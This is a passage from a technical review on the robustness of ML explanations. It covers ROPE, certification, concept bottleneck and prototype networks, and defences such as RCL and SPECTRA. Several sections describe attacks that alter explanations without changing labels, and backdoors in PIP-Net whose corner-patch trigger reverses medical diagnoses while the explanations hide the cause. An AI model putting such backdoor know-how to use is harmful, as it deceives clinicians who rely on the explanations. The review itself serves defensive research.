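For a linear explanation, ROPE repeatedly finds a damaging shift for an input and then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the loss at the shifted input. To find the shift, it treats the loss as linear near x and maximises g·δ over Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear. For this Δ, the solution changes the feature with the largest gradient in absolute value by δ_max, then the feature with the next largest,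 and so on until the sizes of the changes add up to s₀. For example, if g = (3, −2, 0.5), δ_max = 1 and s₀ = 1.5, the shift is (1, −0.5, 0).

The gradient g depends partly on how the output of f changes with the input, which someone who can only query the black box does not know. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not explain how they obtain this information. Extra queries could provide an estimate if f is smooth. But the output of a random forest or a set of boosted trees is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even near a jump.

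Rules cannot be adjusted by gradient steps, so ROPE draws k random shifts and uses the most damaging of them. The explanation is a decision set, which is a list of rules such as "if age ≥ 45 and there is a previous arrest, then high risk". The algorithm chooses a limited number of rules to maximise

−disagreement + λ · coverage.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. A rule's disagreement is the share of inputs to which it applies but for which the black box gives a different label on at least one shifted copy. Total disagreement is the sum of these shares over all the rules.

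To keep the optimisation manageable, ROPE uses only the original input to determine whether a rule applies. If a shift moves someone from age 46 to 44, the rule above no longer applies, but ROPE still counts it as wrong if the black box changes its label. ROPE also never checks the rule on someone aged 44 whom a shift would move to 46.

The local search that chooses the rules is guaranteed to reach about a quarter of the objective's best possible value. This guarantee is weak because Lakkaraju and colleagues add a constant to keep the objective from going negative. With their setting of λ = 5, an explanation with no rules would satisfy the guarantee if the constant were above about 1.7.

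### Bail, school and health records

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets, each of which contains two groups:

- Bail records for 31,000 defendants in two US state courts. The label is whether the defendant committed a new crime while on bail.
- School records for 19,000 students in two districts. The label is whether the student graduated on time.
- Health records for 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The label is whether the patient has a diagnosis of diabetes.

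They fitted each explanation on one group and measured its fidelity on both. They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP and MUSE, an earlier method that fits rule sets to a whole dataset. For LIME and SHAP, they selected a few representative inputs and explained each new input with the local model of the nearest one. ROPE used either a single model for the whole dataset or a local model for each cluster of similar inputs.

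The table shows fidelity on the original group and then on the other group, for a black box that is a five-layer neural network.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
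| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 0 to 7 per cent of its original value for ROPE and by 12 to 23 per cent for the other methods. The results were similar when the black box was a random forest, boosted trees or a support vector machine, where fidelity fell by 1 to 4 per cent for ROPE and by 11 to 25 per cent for the others.

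An explanation that loses little fidelity after a shift may still be a poor one. The single logistic model lost little on the bail data, but it started at 0.61, compared with 0.79 for LIME, and was still below LIME after the shift. It did not beat LIME on the other group in any of the three datasets. The evidence is much stronger for the versions with several local models, which matched or beat LIME on the original bail data and had higher fidelity than every comparison method after all three shifts.

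A score of 0.61 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the black box predicts its most common label. If the black box labelled 60 per cent of defendants low risk, an explanation that always predicted "low risk" would have a fidelity of 0.60. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) addresses this by measuring whether a simple model improves on a stated reference predictor.

The worst-case objective may not account for all of ROPE's advantage over LIME and SHAP. ROPE fits each local model to a whole cluster, whereas LIME and SHAP fit theirs around a single input. The experiment then applies those models to inputs further away. Ordinary logistic models fitted to the same clusters would have separated the effect of the objective from the effect of fitting to clusters, but the paper does not include them. The comparison with MUSE is more informative because MUSE also fits rules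 to the data, but without a worst-case objective. Its fidelity fell by 21 to 23 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for ROPE with several rule sets. This suggests the objective helps, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

Each dataset also provides only one real shift. To test more, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated datasets of 5,000 points with between 2 and 10 features and varied the features' correlations, means or variances. When the correlations changed, as in the example with x₁ and x₂, the fidelity of ROPE's explanations fell by less than 10 per cent, while the fidelity of the other methods' explanations fell further. LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE when only the means or variances changed. These results are a weaker guide to practice because the generated datasets had random labels, which gave the networks no real pattern to learn.

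### Stability under random noise

In a separate test of stability, Lakkaraju and colleagues used 5,000 synthetic points and refitted each explanation after adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2 to the data. ROPE's original and refitted explanations were 18 to 21 per cent more similar than those of the other methods.

This is evidence of stability under ordinary noise but not under attack, because nobody searched for the perturbation that would change the explanation most. ROPE's objective penalises disagreement between E and f, but two quite different explanations can both agree closely with f, so the objective does not directly limit how much the explanation changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest designing attacks on ROPE and extending it to saliency maps as future work.

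ROPE has therefore not been shown to defend against the attacks on image attributions that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) lists ROPE with methods that train a network to keep its gradients stable, although ROPE does not train the network.

### Certifying where an explanation holds

A later method provides a limited form of the guarantee that ROPE lacks. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) starts with an explanation of one input and looks for the largest ℓ∞ box around that input in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. Fidelity is 1 − |f(x) − E(x)|, and the threshold is usually 0.75. The paper's algorithm, Ecertify, queries the model at points in a box, then tries a larger box if every point passes or a smaller one if any point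 fails. It needs no gradients and certifies the original model instead of a smoothed copy.

The guarantee depends on the share of the box where fidelity is too low, which Ecertify has to estimate. If that share is 1 per cent, 1,000 uniform random queries will almost certainly find a bad point, but if it is 0.01 per cent, they will miss the bad region about 90 per cent of the time. In a ten-dimensional test where the correct half-width was 0.1, one version of the algorithm returned an average of 0.117 even with a budget of 10,000 queries for each box it checked, so some of its certified boxes were too large. Still, Ecertify should work with a local ROPE model, since it needs only the explanation and queries to the black box.

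### Why one simple model cannot fit everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a limit on any simple explanation of a more complex model. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any simple model can achieve. Then for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This follows almost directly from the definition of d, and such a neighbourhood may contain only unusual inputs. But it helps to explain ROPE's results. A single logistic model has to fit the whole dataset, so its errors are large even before any shift, while each of several local models only has to fit part of it.

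An explanation can lose fidelity mainly in one part of the population. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range and measured how well a linear model imitated it outside that range. Fidelity remained stable in the highest-income tenth but fell to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth, where the network was highly nonlinear.

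An explanation's fidelity can also differ between groups within a single dataset. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. When LIME explained a network that predicted bar exam results, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. An explanation with good average fidelity could therefore become much less faithful if the model were used where that group was more common.

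Balagopalan and colleagues tried a different form of robust fitting, which trains the local model, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and retrains it. This narrowed LIME's gaps between groups on three of the four datasets when the black box was a network, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. ROPE might help with small differences between groups, but its shifts do not represent groups explicitly, and its reported experiments do not break down fidelity by race or sex.

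### Alternatives beyond tabular data

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues also criticise ROPE because adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and because the method seems to suit mainly tabular data. All of ROPE's experiments use tabular data, where changing a few features has a clear meaning, which is usually not true of changing a few pixels in an image.

Their alternative, LINEX, draws two samples of points around an input and fits a linear model to each. The two models take turns adjusting their coefficients within a size limit, and the explanation is the sum of the two models. In the simplest case, a feature scores zero if its best coefficients in the two samples have opposite signs. If the signs agree, its score is the coefficient closer to zero. For example, 0.6 and −0.4 give 0, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4.

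On a small dataset of iris flowers, the explanations of neighbouring flowers differed by an average of 0.044 with LINEX and 0.319 with LIME, and the two methods had about the same error in imitating the black box. On Fashion-MNIST, the stability came with a larger imitation error. With realistic neighbouring images, the error was 0.100 for LINEX and 0.001 for a variant of LIME. The experiments did not include ROPE, so they do not show whether LINEX or ROPE handles a shift better.

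Later papers study similar problems in other kinds of model. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains a graph neural network by training a substitute that can also handle weighted connections, then checks that the two give similar predictions and gradient explanations. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. On GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, these descriptions lost little faithfulness on text from a different period, but more on text from a different domain or under adversarial changes.

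*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes measuring how much the average attribution changes under a small, non-adversarial shift in the data. But a change in attribution does not always mean the explanation is faulty. For f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x, so if the average input moves from 0 to 0.1, the average gradient correctly moves from 0 to 0.2.

### When the model changes too

ROPE assumes that the black box stays fixed while the data shift. In practice, a bank might retrain its model on new data, and an explanation that was accurate last year could then be wrong. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023) gives the example of a rejected applicant who raises their income as advised, only to find that the updated model gives more weight to credit score.

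One paper derives bounds that link the change in a network's gradients after retraining to the size of the data shift, the network's curvature, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). Its experiments on income, credit and life-expectancy data support the prediction that lower curvature and stronger weight decay make explanations more stable, even among models with similar accuracy.

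Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, apply ROPE's worst-case approach to advice on how to reverse a model's decision. Their method, ROAR, looks for a change that takes little effort and would reverse the decision under every small shift in the model's parameters. To do this, it perturbs a linear approximation of the model rather than the inputs, as ROPE does. In tests on lending and education data, ROAR's advice was much more likely than that of existing methods to remain valid after the model changed, and it did not take much more effort to follow.

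## Attacks and defences for networks with built-in explanations

An attacker can change the explanation an intrinsically interpretable network gives without changing its label, as with a saliency map. Although the network computes its label from its explanation, many explanations can lead to the same label. If a network calls a bird a crow whenever three concept scores add up to more than 1.5, then the scores (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both produce the label "crow", and an attacker can move the network from one set of scores to the other.

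### What counts as the explanation

A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into a list of concept scores and f turns those scores into a label. The explanation is the list g(x). Developers train g on images that people have annotated with concepts. In sequential training, they train g, freeze it, and then train f on its output. In joint training, they train both at once to minimize a weighted sum of the label error and the concept error.

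The self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 learn their own concepts and weight them differently for each input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight. The explanation consists of both, with training images to illustrate each concept. A penalty during training keeps the weights stable, in the sense that for any x close to x₀,

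‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

This condition limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts, but not how fast the concepts change relative to the image. Suppose that both weights are 1 and a tiny change to the image moves the concept scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The output is still 1, and the condition holds even with L = 0 because the weights don't change, but the explanation now attributes most of the output to the second concept instead of the first.

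Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe the best-known design, ProtoPNet. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Each stored prototype p is the feature vector of a patch from a training image, and its similarity to a grid vector z is

s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖₂ + 1) / (‖z − p‖₂ + ε)),

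where ε is a small positive constant. The prototype's score is its highest similarity anywhere on the grid, and a final layer converts all the scores into a label. The explanation shows the user which training patches scored highest and where the network found them in the new image. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69. A similarity of 4, which is very high in practice, requires a distance below 0.02.

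### Changing the explanation but not the label

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited the gap in the stability condition. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small perturbations that made one digit's concept scores resemble another's, with a penalty for changing the label. In one example, the network still classified the image as a 9 and the weights θ barely changed, but the concept scores were close to those of a 2. Across the test set, an attacked image's concept scores were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than an ordinary image's scores are to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

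They also attacked an earlier prototype network, which compares the whole image with 15 stored digits. Its weights are constant, so it satisfies the stability condition perfectly. The attack increased the distances between an image of a 2 and the two prototypes of a 2 from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The nearest prototype was then a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2 because its final layer uses all 15 distances. Treating the nearest prototype as the reason for the label therefore simplifies the calculation even without an attack.

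Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 76 levels out of 255. That limit is common for images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it is large for photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues needed only 8 levels to mislead ProtoPNet on photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Their attack lowers a prototype's similarity to the image region where the network found it and raises its similarity to a region the attacker chooses. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but matched the stomach, with higher similarity, in the perturbed one.

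An attack counted as successful if it moved any of the five highest-scoring prototypes. In tests on 200 correctly classified photographs, attacks succeeded on 99.5 per cent for a ResNet-18 and 93 per cent for a ResNet-34. The success rate for moving a single prototype chosen in advance could be lower.

A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues involved no attacker. They trained ProtoPNet on data in which half of the species had heavily compressed JPEG images, which can easily happen when photographs come from several sources. With a ResNet-18, the network was 80 per cent accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45 per cent on the original test images. It had learned to use the compression artefacts, but its explanations did not reveal this because they showed heads and wings as usual.

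#### Erasing, introducing and confounding concepts

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, defined three goals for an attacker who wants to change the concepts in a bottleneck model but keep the label:

- Erasure makes the model miss a concept that it previously found in the image.
- Introduction makes it report concepts that it previously found absent.
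- Confounding does both at once, to make the new list of concepts as different as possible from the old one.

The researchers ran their tests on three datasets. ConceptMNIST, which they built by extending MNIST, has ten concepts that name the digit and two for straight and curved lines. CUB has 112 concepts for features such as wing colour. OAI contains the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, with ten clinical measurements and an arthritis grade. For each dataset, the researchers started with 500 test images and skipped those where the model's label was wrong or its concepts were already inaccurate.

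Against jointly trained models, erasure succeeded for 67 per cent of the targeted concepts on ConceptMNIST, 66 per cent on CUB and 62 per cent on OAI. An attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4 per cent, so concepts are rarely erased by accident. The success rates are not fully comparable, because the datasets used different criteria for erasure. On ConceptMNIST and CUB, a score only had to fall below 0.5, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would count even though it might hardly affect f. On OAI, the score had to change by more than 2, which Sinha and colleagues consider enough to alter a diagnosis.

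The introduction attack added 33 per cent as many concepts as the model had originally found on CUB, and 114 per cent as many on ConceptMNIST. The models kept more than 90 per cent of their original concepts. A ConceptMNIST digit has only two or three concepts, so 114 per cent means about two or three false ones. The attack does not apply to OAI, where every concept has a numerical value and none is absent.

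Confounding reduced the Jaccard similarity of the two concept lists (the number of concepts in both divided by the number in either) to 0.38 on ConceptMNIST and 0.20 on CUB. For example, two lists of 30 concepts with 10 in common have a similarity of 0.20. On OAI, confounding changed the concept values by 0.57 on average.

These attacks may have been more visible than those on ProtoPNet. The limit for CUB was 0.2 per pixel value, which is 51 levels on the 0 to 255 scale if values run from 0 to 1. The limits for the other datasets, 30 and 10, are evidently on another scale. The settings also conflict. A thousand steps of 0.0001 can change a value by at most 0.1, so raising the CUB limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should have had no effect, but it increased erasure from 65 to 99 per cent.

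### Attacks on the trained model

An attacker who controls the model can do more than one who can only alter its input. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a transformer-based prototype network, to recognise birds. They then replaced each bird prototype with the patch that had the most similar features in a set of car photographs, and retrained the final layer.

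Accuracy fell from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent for the best of three transformers and from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent for the smallest. One manipulated model recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye scored 3.23 out of 4 for similarity to a car headlight. The final layer receives only similarity scores, so a headlight works as well as an eye if the two have similar feature vectors. Like the experiments on ProtoPNet, this shows that patches can be close in feature space without looking alike to a person.

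Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to detect malignant skin lesions or abnormal bones. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. In these attacks, a small patch in the corner of the image reverses the diagnosis. In the "disguising" version, the explanation stays close to the original, so it does not point to the patch. In the "red herring" version, the explanation changes to show other evidence for the false diagnosis.

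The disguised backdoor reversed 75 to 91 per cent of the diagnoses, depending on the network and dataset, and the red herring reversed 78 to 97 per cent. The red herring left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged for ConvNeXt, the most vulnerable network, but some of the ResNets lost 5 or 6 percentage points. Inspecting the prototypes would not reveal the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them do not contain the patch.

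These attacks differ in aim from erasure and introduction, because the backdoor changes the label and the explanation hides the cause. Baniecki and Biecek did not test a defence, but they suggest concept bottleneck models as a safer choice, because an attacker cannot swap a labelled concept for a car part and a user could compare the named concepts with the image. That argument is reasonable for prototype replacement, but they ran no backdoor attacks on bottleneck models.

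### Robust Concept Learning

Sinha and colleagues developed a defence specifically for concept-based models, having argued that defences for post-hoc explanations could not be directly adopted. Their method, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. For each training image x, it takes several small steps to find a nearby image x̃ on which g makes large concept errors. It then updates the network to reduce

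γ · (label error on x) + λ · (concept error on x) + α · (concept error on x̃),

where γ, λ and α are weights. The published pseudocode uses the label error on x̃ in the last term instead, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

RCL works with joint training or with a hybrid schedule, which trains only g for the first half of the epochs (passes through the data), then the whole model at a lower learning rate. The hybrid schedule is a compromise between sequential training, which gave more accurate concepts on CUB, and joint training, which gave more accurate labels. The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased, followed by the error rates (%) on unperturbed CUB images.

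| Training | Erased, ConceptMNIST | Erased, CUB | Erased, OAI | Label error, CUB | Concept error, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 | 19 | 13 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 | 24 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 | 21 | 11 |
| RCL, joint | 22 | 32 | 5 | 27 | 19 |
| RCL, hybrid | 18 | 23 | 1 | 28 | 18 |

Joint training left concepts easier to erase than sequential training on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues explain that concept scores are more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label when the label error also shapes g. A score for "black wing" might then depend partly on other features of species that have black wings, and an attacker could change those features instead. On CUB, the joint loss also gave each concept's error only a thousandth of the weight of the label error, so each concept's error had little effect on g's training. No experiment separates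 these causes. The pattern also does not hold for every attack, since confounding changed the OAI concepts by 1.06 on average after sequential training, compared with 0.57 after joint training.

Most of RCL's benefit comes from the perturbed images, not the schedule. On CUB, the hybrid schedule alone reduced erasure from 66 to 59 per cent, while adding perturbed images to joint training reduced it to 32 per cent. Combining the two reduced it to 23 per cent. RCL also made confounding less effective, raising the Jaccard similarity on CUB from 0.20 to about 0.5. For introduction on CUB, the hybrid version's rate is 23 per cent in the main results but 7 per cent in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the hybrid version beats the joint version's 13 per cent.

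The label error rose substantially on CUB, from 19 to 28 per cent, but only from 1 to 2 per cent on ConceptMNIST. On OAI, the typical error (root mean square) in the severity grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45, although the concept values became slightly more accurate.

With RCL and the hybrid schedule, the confounding attack changed the concept values on OAI by only 0.0019 on average, about 300 times less than for the joint model. The network may have become that stable, or its gradients may have become too small to guide the attack. Attacks that work without gradients or transfer perturbations from another network could distinguish these explanations, but Sinha and colleagues report none. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes RCL as smoothing a sparse concept space, but RCL provides no certificate.

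### A wider margin between classes

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, considers an attacker who changes the concepts in order to change the label. If f is linear, each class has a score w·c + b, where c is the list of concept scores. To make class t overtake the current class y, the shortest change to c has length

(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂.

Suppose a model has two concepts, with weights (2, 0) for "hawk" and (0, 1) for "crane" and no constants. A bird with concept scores (0.5, 0.4) scores 1.0 as a hawk and 0.4 as a crane. The smallest change to the concept scores that makes the two class scores equal has length 0.6/√5, or about 0.27.

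Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a longer distance. He tested it on 15 of the 200 CUB species, with 312 concepts. Without the term, the distance was 0.46 and the accuracy 72.2 per cent. With a weight of 0.083 on the term, the distance rose to 14.3 and accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, the distance was about 4,250 and accuracy 61.6 per cent. The abstract reports a distance of over 4,200 together with an accuracy loss of about 2 points, but these results come from different weights.

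A distance of 4,250 is also impossible under the paper's own definition. All 312 concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that ever predicts more than one species must change its answer within that distance, so 4,250 cannot be the shortest change that alters the label. The figure of 14.3 is close enough to the maximum to need checking too.

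A longer distance in concept space also does not guarantee that an attacker must change the image more. Sridhar proves that the image must change by at least the concept distance divided by g's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the concept scores can change as the image changes. But SPECTRA's extra term uses only the annotated concepts and the weights of f, so it does nothing to lower that constant. The pixel-level evidence is mainly two example photographs where an ordinary model changed its label and SPECTRA did not.

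Even if SPECTRA works as intended, it protects the label and not the explanation. In the hawk example, an attacker can change the concept scores by up to 0.27 in any direction without changing the label. Widening the margin allows larger changes, so SPECTRA could make erasure and introduction easier. A model whose concepts must be stable would still require something like RCL.

### Defences for prototype networks

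Hoffmann and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training on labels, although it was not designed to keep prototypes in place. It cut the success rate of their attack from 99.5 to 34 per cent on the ResNet-18 and from 93 to 27 per cent on the ResNet-34. But accuracy on unperturbed photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent respectively, a much larger drop than RCL's on the same bird dataset.

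The JPEG problem was easier to reduce. Compressing half of the training images at random, regardless of species, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on the original test images from 45 to 76 per cent, while its accuracy on compressed images fell from 80 to 75 per cent. Removing the compression also changed the similarity scores less than before, though it still changed them somewhat. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) therefore recommends training on the image variations likely to occur in use.

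Another approach changes the architecture. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines a stability score, which is the share of test images where a prototype still matches the same part of the object, such as a bird's beak, after the image is perturbed, for example with noise. The paper adds two modules to ProtoPNet, one that aligns the features of shallow and deep layers and one that combines prototype scores. Together they improved stability and made each prototype match the same part more consistently across images.

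### Are interpretable networks more robust to begin with?

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) compared models that rate the emotions in film music. Their bottleneck model estimates seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then combines them linearly into eight emotion ratings. One comparison model predicts emotions directly. Another has the same seven-unit bottleneck but is not trained on the musical qualities, which makes it a good control for the architecture.

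An attack that slightly altered the audio increased the errors of the two black-box models much more than those of the interpretable model. The interpretable model was about as robust as versions of the black-box models trained on attacked examples. On unaltered music it was slightly less accurate. Its predicted ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black-box models.

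The musical concepts may not fully explain the gain in robustness. Hoedt and colleagues trained the black-box models only on the emotion dataset of 360 excerpts, but they trained the interpretable model on both that dataset and 5,000 excerpts annotated with musical qualities. The extra data could have improved robustness even if the concepts meant nothing to people. The statistical test also appears to treat ten runs on the same 36 test excerpts as 360 independent results. The experiment measured only the emotion ratings, so an attack might still have changed the predicted musical qualities.

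*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) presents a small network that tells a handwritten 3 from a 5, with every layer designed to be understandable. Without adversarial training, it was 92 per cent accurate under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. But the layer mainly responsible for its interpretability, which matches recognisable pen strokes, is easily fooled when applied directly to the image. Most of the protection comes from an earlier layer that sorts pixels into off, undecided and on. It treats values below about 0.37 as off and values above about 0.56 as on, so it still reads a black pixel as off and a white one as on after a change of 0.3. This works for digits, but photographs have many intermediate shades.

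In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why earlier studies of bottleneck models disagreed. Rasheed and colleagues had found in 2024 that bottlenecks made labels more robust to weak and moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that the concepts were fragile. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the predicted label, f(g(x)), and the second concerns the predicted concepts, g(x).

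Zhang and colleagues compared the models under the same conditions, using an image generator that can either vary a picture gradually or switch named concepts on and off. On generated bird images, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than a standard network under random changes of both kinds, but only the difference with five switched concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under a gradient-based attack, the bottleneck model was more robust than the standard network to gradual changes but less robust to switched concepts. On an easier dataset of ten object classes, neither model changed its label much.

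Adding concepts did not consistently help either. On the object dataset, with the largest number of concepts switched, the bottleneck model changed its label slightly less often than the standard one when there were 27 concepts (9.29 against 9.42 per cent) and slightly more often when there were 36 (3.11 against 2.65 per cent). All these results are for generated images and bottlenecks added to already trained networks, so models trained with concepts from the start may behave differently.

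## Do post-hoc defences work for networks with built-in explanations?

Sinha and colleagues ruled out using three existing defences on concept bottleneck models before introducing Robust Concept Learning. They wrote that the methods of Levine and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Mangla and colleagues "cannot be directly adopted here" because those methods address only post-hoc explanations. They gave this reason in one sentence and reported no experiment to support it.

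A method designed for post-hoc explanations might still work for built-in ones, unless something about a built-in explanation breaks it. Since the three methods protect different things, the reason for failure has to be different for each.

### What stands in the way of each method

A developer can smooth a saliency map without changing the prediction, because the network does not use the map. A bottleneck model computes its label from the concept scores, so smoothing those scores changes the predictor. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) similarly describes the explanations of prototype networks as "the actual computations of the model". If a developer smoothed the concept scores only for display, the label would no longer be computed from the scores shown, and the explanation would become post-hoc.

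The guarantee of Levine and colleagues is also a poor fit for concepts, because it covers their ranking, while Sinha and colleagues count a concept as present if its score reaches a threshold. If an attacker lowers the scores from (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10), the top three concepts stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5 the attacker has erased all three.

Sparsified SmoothGrad can still be used unchanged in one way, which is to smooth the saliency map for a single concept score, such as "black wing". This would protect the map of where the network detected the concept, but not the score itself. The map may not be worth protecting, since Sinha and colleagues cite work by Margeloiu and colleagues in which such maps failed to capture the concept's position in the image.

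ROPE has a more basic problem because it fits a separate simple model to imitate an unchanged black box, and a bottleneck model does not need an imitation. Lakkaraju and colleagues did test ROPE on interpretable models treated as black boxes. They report that its explanations, when fitted to shifted data, resembled the original model much more closely than those of other methods did. But they used the interpretable models only to check the explanations. Someone who already has an interpretable model gains little from a good copy of it, and a copy would not stop an attacker from changing the concept scores.

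ROPE's training objective transfers to networks with built-in explanations better than ROPE itself does. Replacing the simple model with the concept predictor g, and the black box's output with the annotated concepts, gives essentially the adversarial part of Robust Concept Learning. Sinha and colleagues therefore use the same principle as ROPE, but to train the predictor itself rather than an imitation.

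Saliency-based training protects the label, but concept attacks are designed to leave the label unchanged. This problem would be just as serious for a post-hoc map, so the difference between post-hoc and built-in explanations doesn't matter here.

### A certificate for a single concept

The lemma that Levine and colleagues used for saliency maps applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, including a concept probability. They did not apply it to concepts, so the following certificate is derived from their work but is not one of their results.

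Let gⱼ(x) be the model's probability for concept j, ḡⱼ(x) its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and t the threshold. By the lemma, a perturbation δ can change Φ⁻¹(ḡⱼ) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. A concept that is present therefore stays present under every perturbation shorter than

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(ḡⱼ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

With a smoothed score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the radius R is 0.2 × 1.28, or about 0.26. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces it to 0.15. The certificate covers both erasing a present concept and introducing an absent one. For an absent concept the two terms swap places, so a score of 0.1 with a threshold of 0.5 also gives a radius of about 0.26.

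Even the published Theorem 1 can certify a concept, at half the radius, if the developer adds a dummy output that always equals t. Smoothing is also an established way to bound a single score. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes certificates that guarantee the top label won't change from those that put lower and upper bounds on a model's confidence.

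Some concepts are measurements instead of probabilities, such as the clinical values in the knee X-ray data. For these, a developer could use the same kind of vote as Anani and colleagues. The model would mark the concept as above or below a cut-off in each noisy copy, and the majority would decide. If a share v of the copies agree, changing the input by less than σΦ⁻¹(v) cannot change the majority, whatever scale the measurement uses.

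Certificates for single concepts also limit the confounding attack. Suppose a model finds 30 of the 112 CUB concepts in a photograph, and at some radius, certificates cover 25 of those 30 and 76 of the 82 absent ones. Within that radius, an attacker can erase at most five concepts and introduce at most six. The concept lists before and after the attack share at least 25 concepts and contain at most 36 between them, so their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.69.

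The same scores can be used to certify the label if it depends on them in a simple way. In the crow example, where three concept scores must add up to more than 1.5, suppose the smoothed scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower them to no less than 0.78, 0.78 and 0.04, which still add up to 1.60. The label "crow" is guaranteed up to a length of about 0.13. A smoothed saliency map can't be used to certify the label this way, because the label does not depend on the map.

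### The price of smoothing a concept layer

The formula uses the average score under noise, which may be much lower than the score for the clean image. If noise hides the colour of a wing and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the radius shrinks from 0.26 to 0.05. The developer would have to retrain g on noisy images to keep the scores high, and some fine details may be impossible to recover at σ = 0.2.

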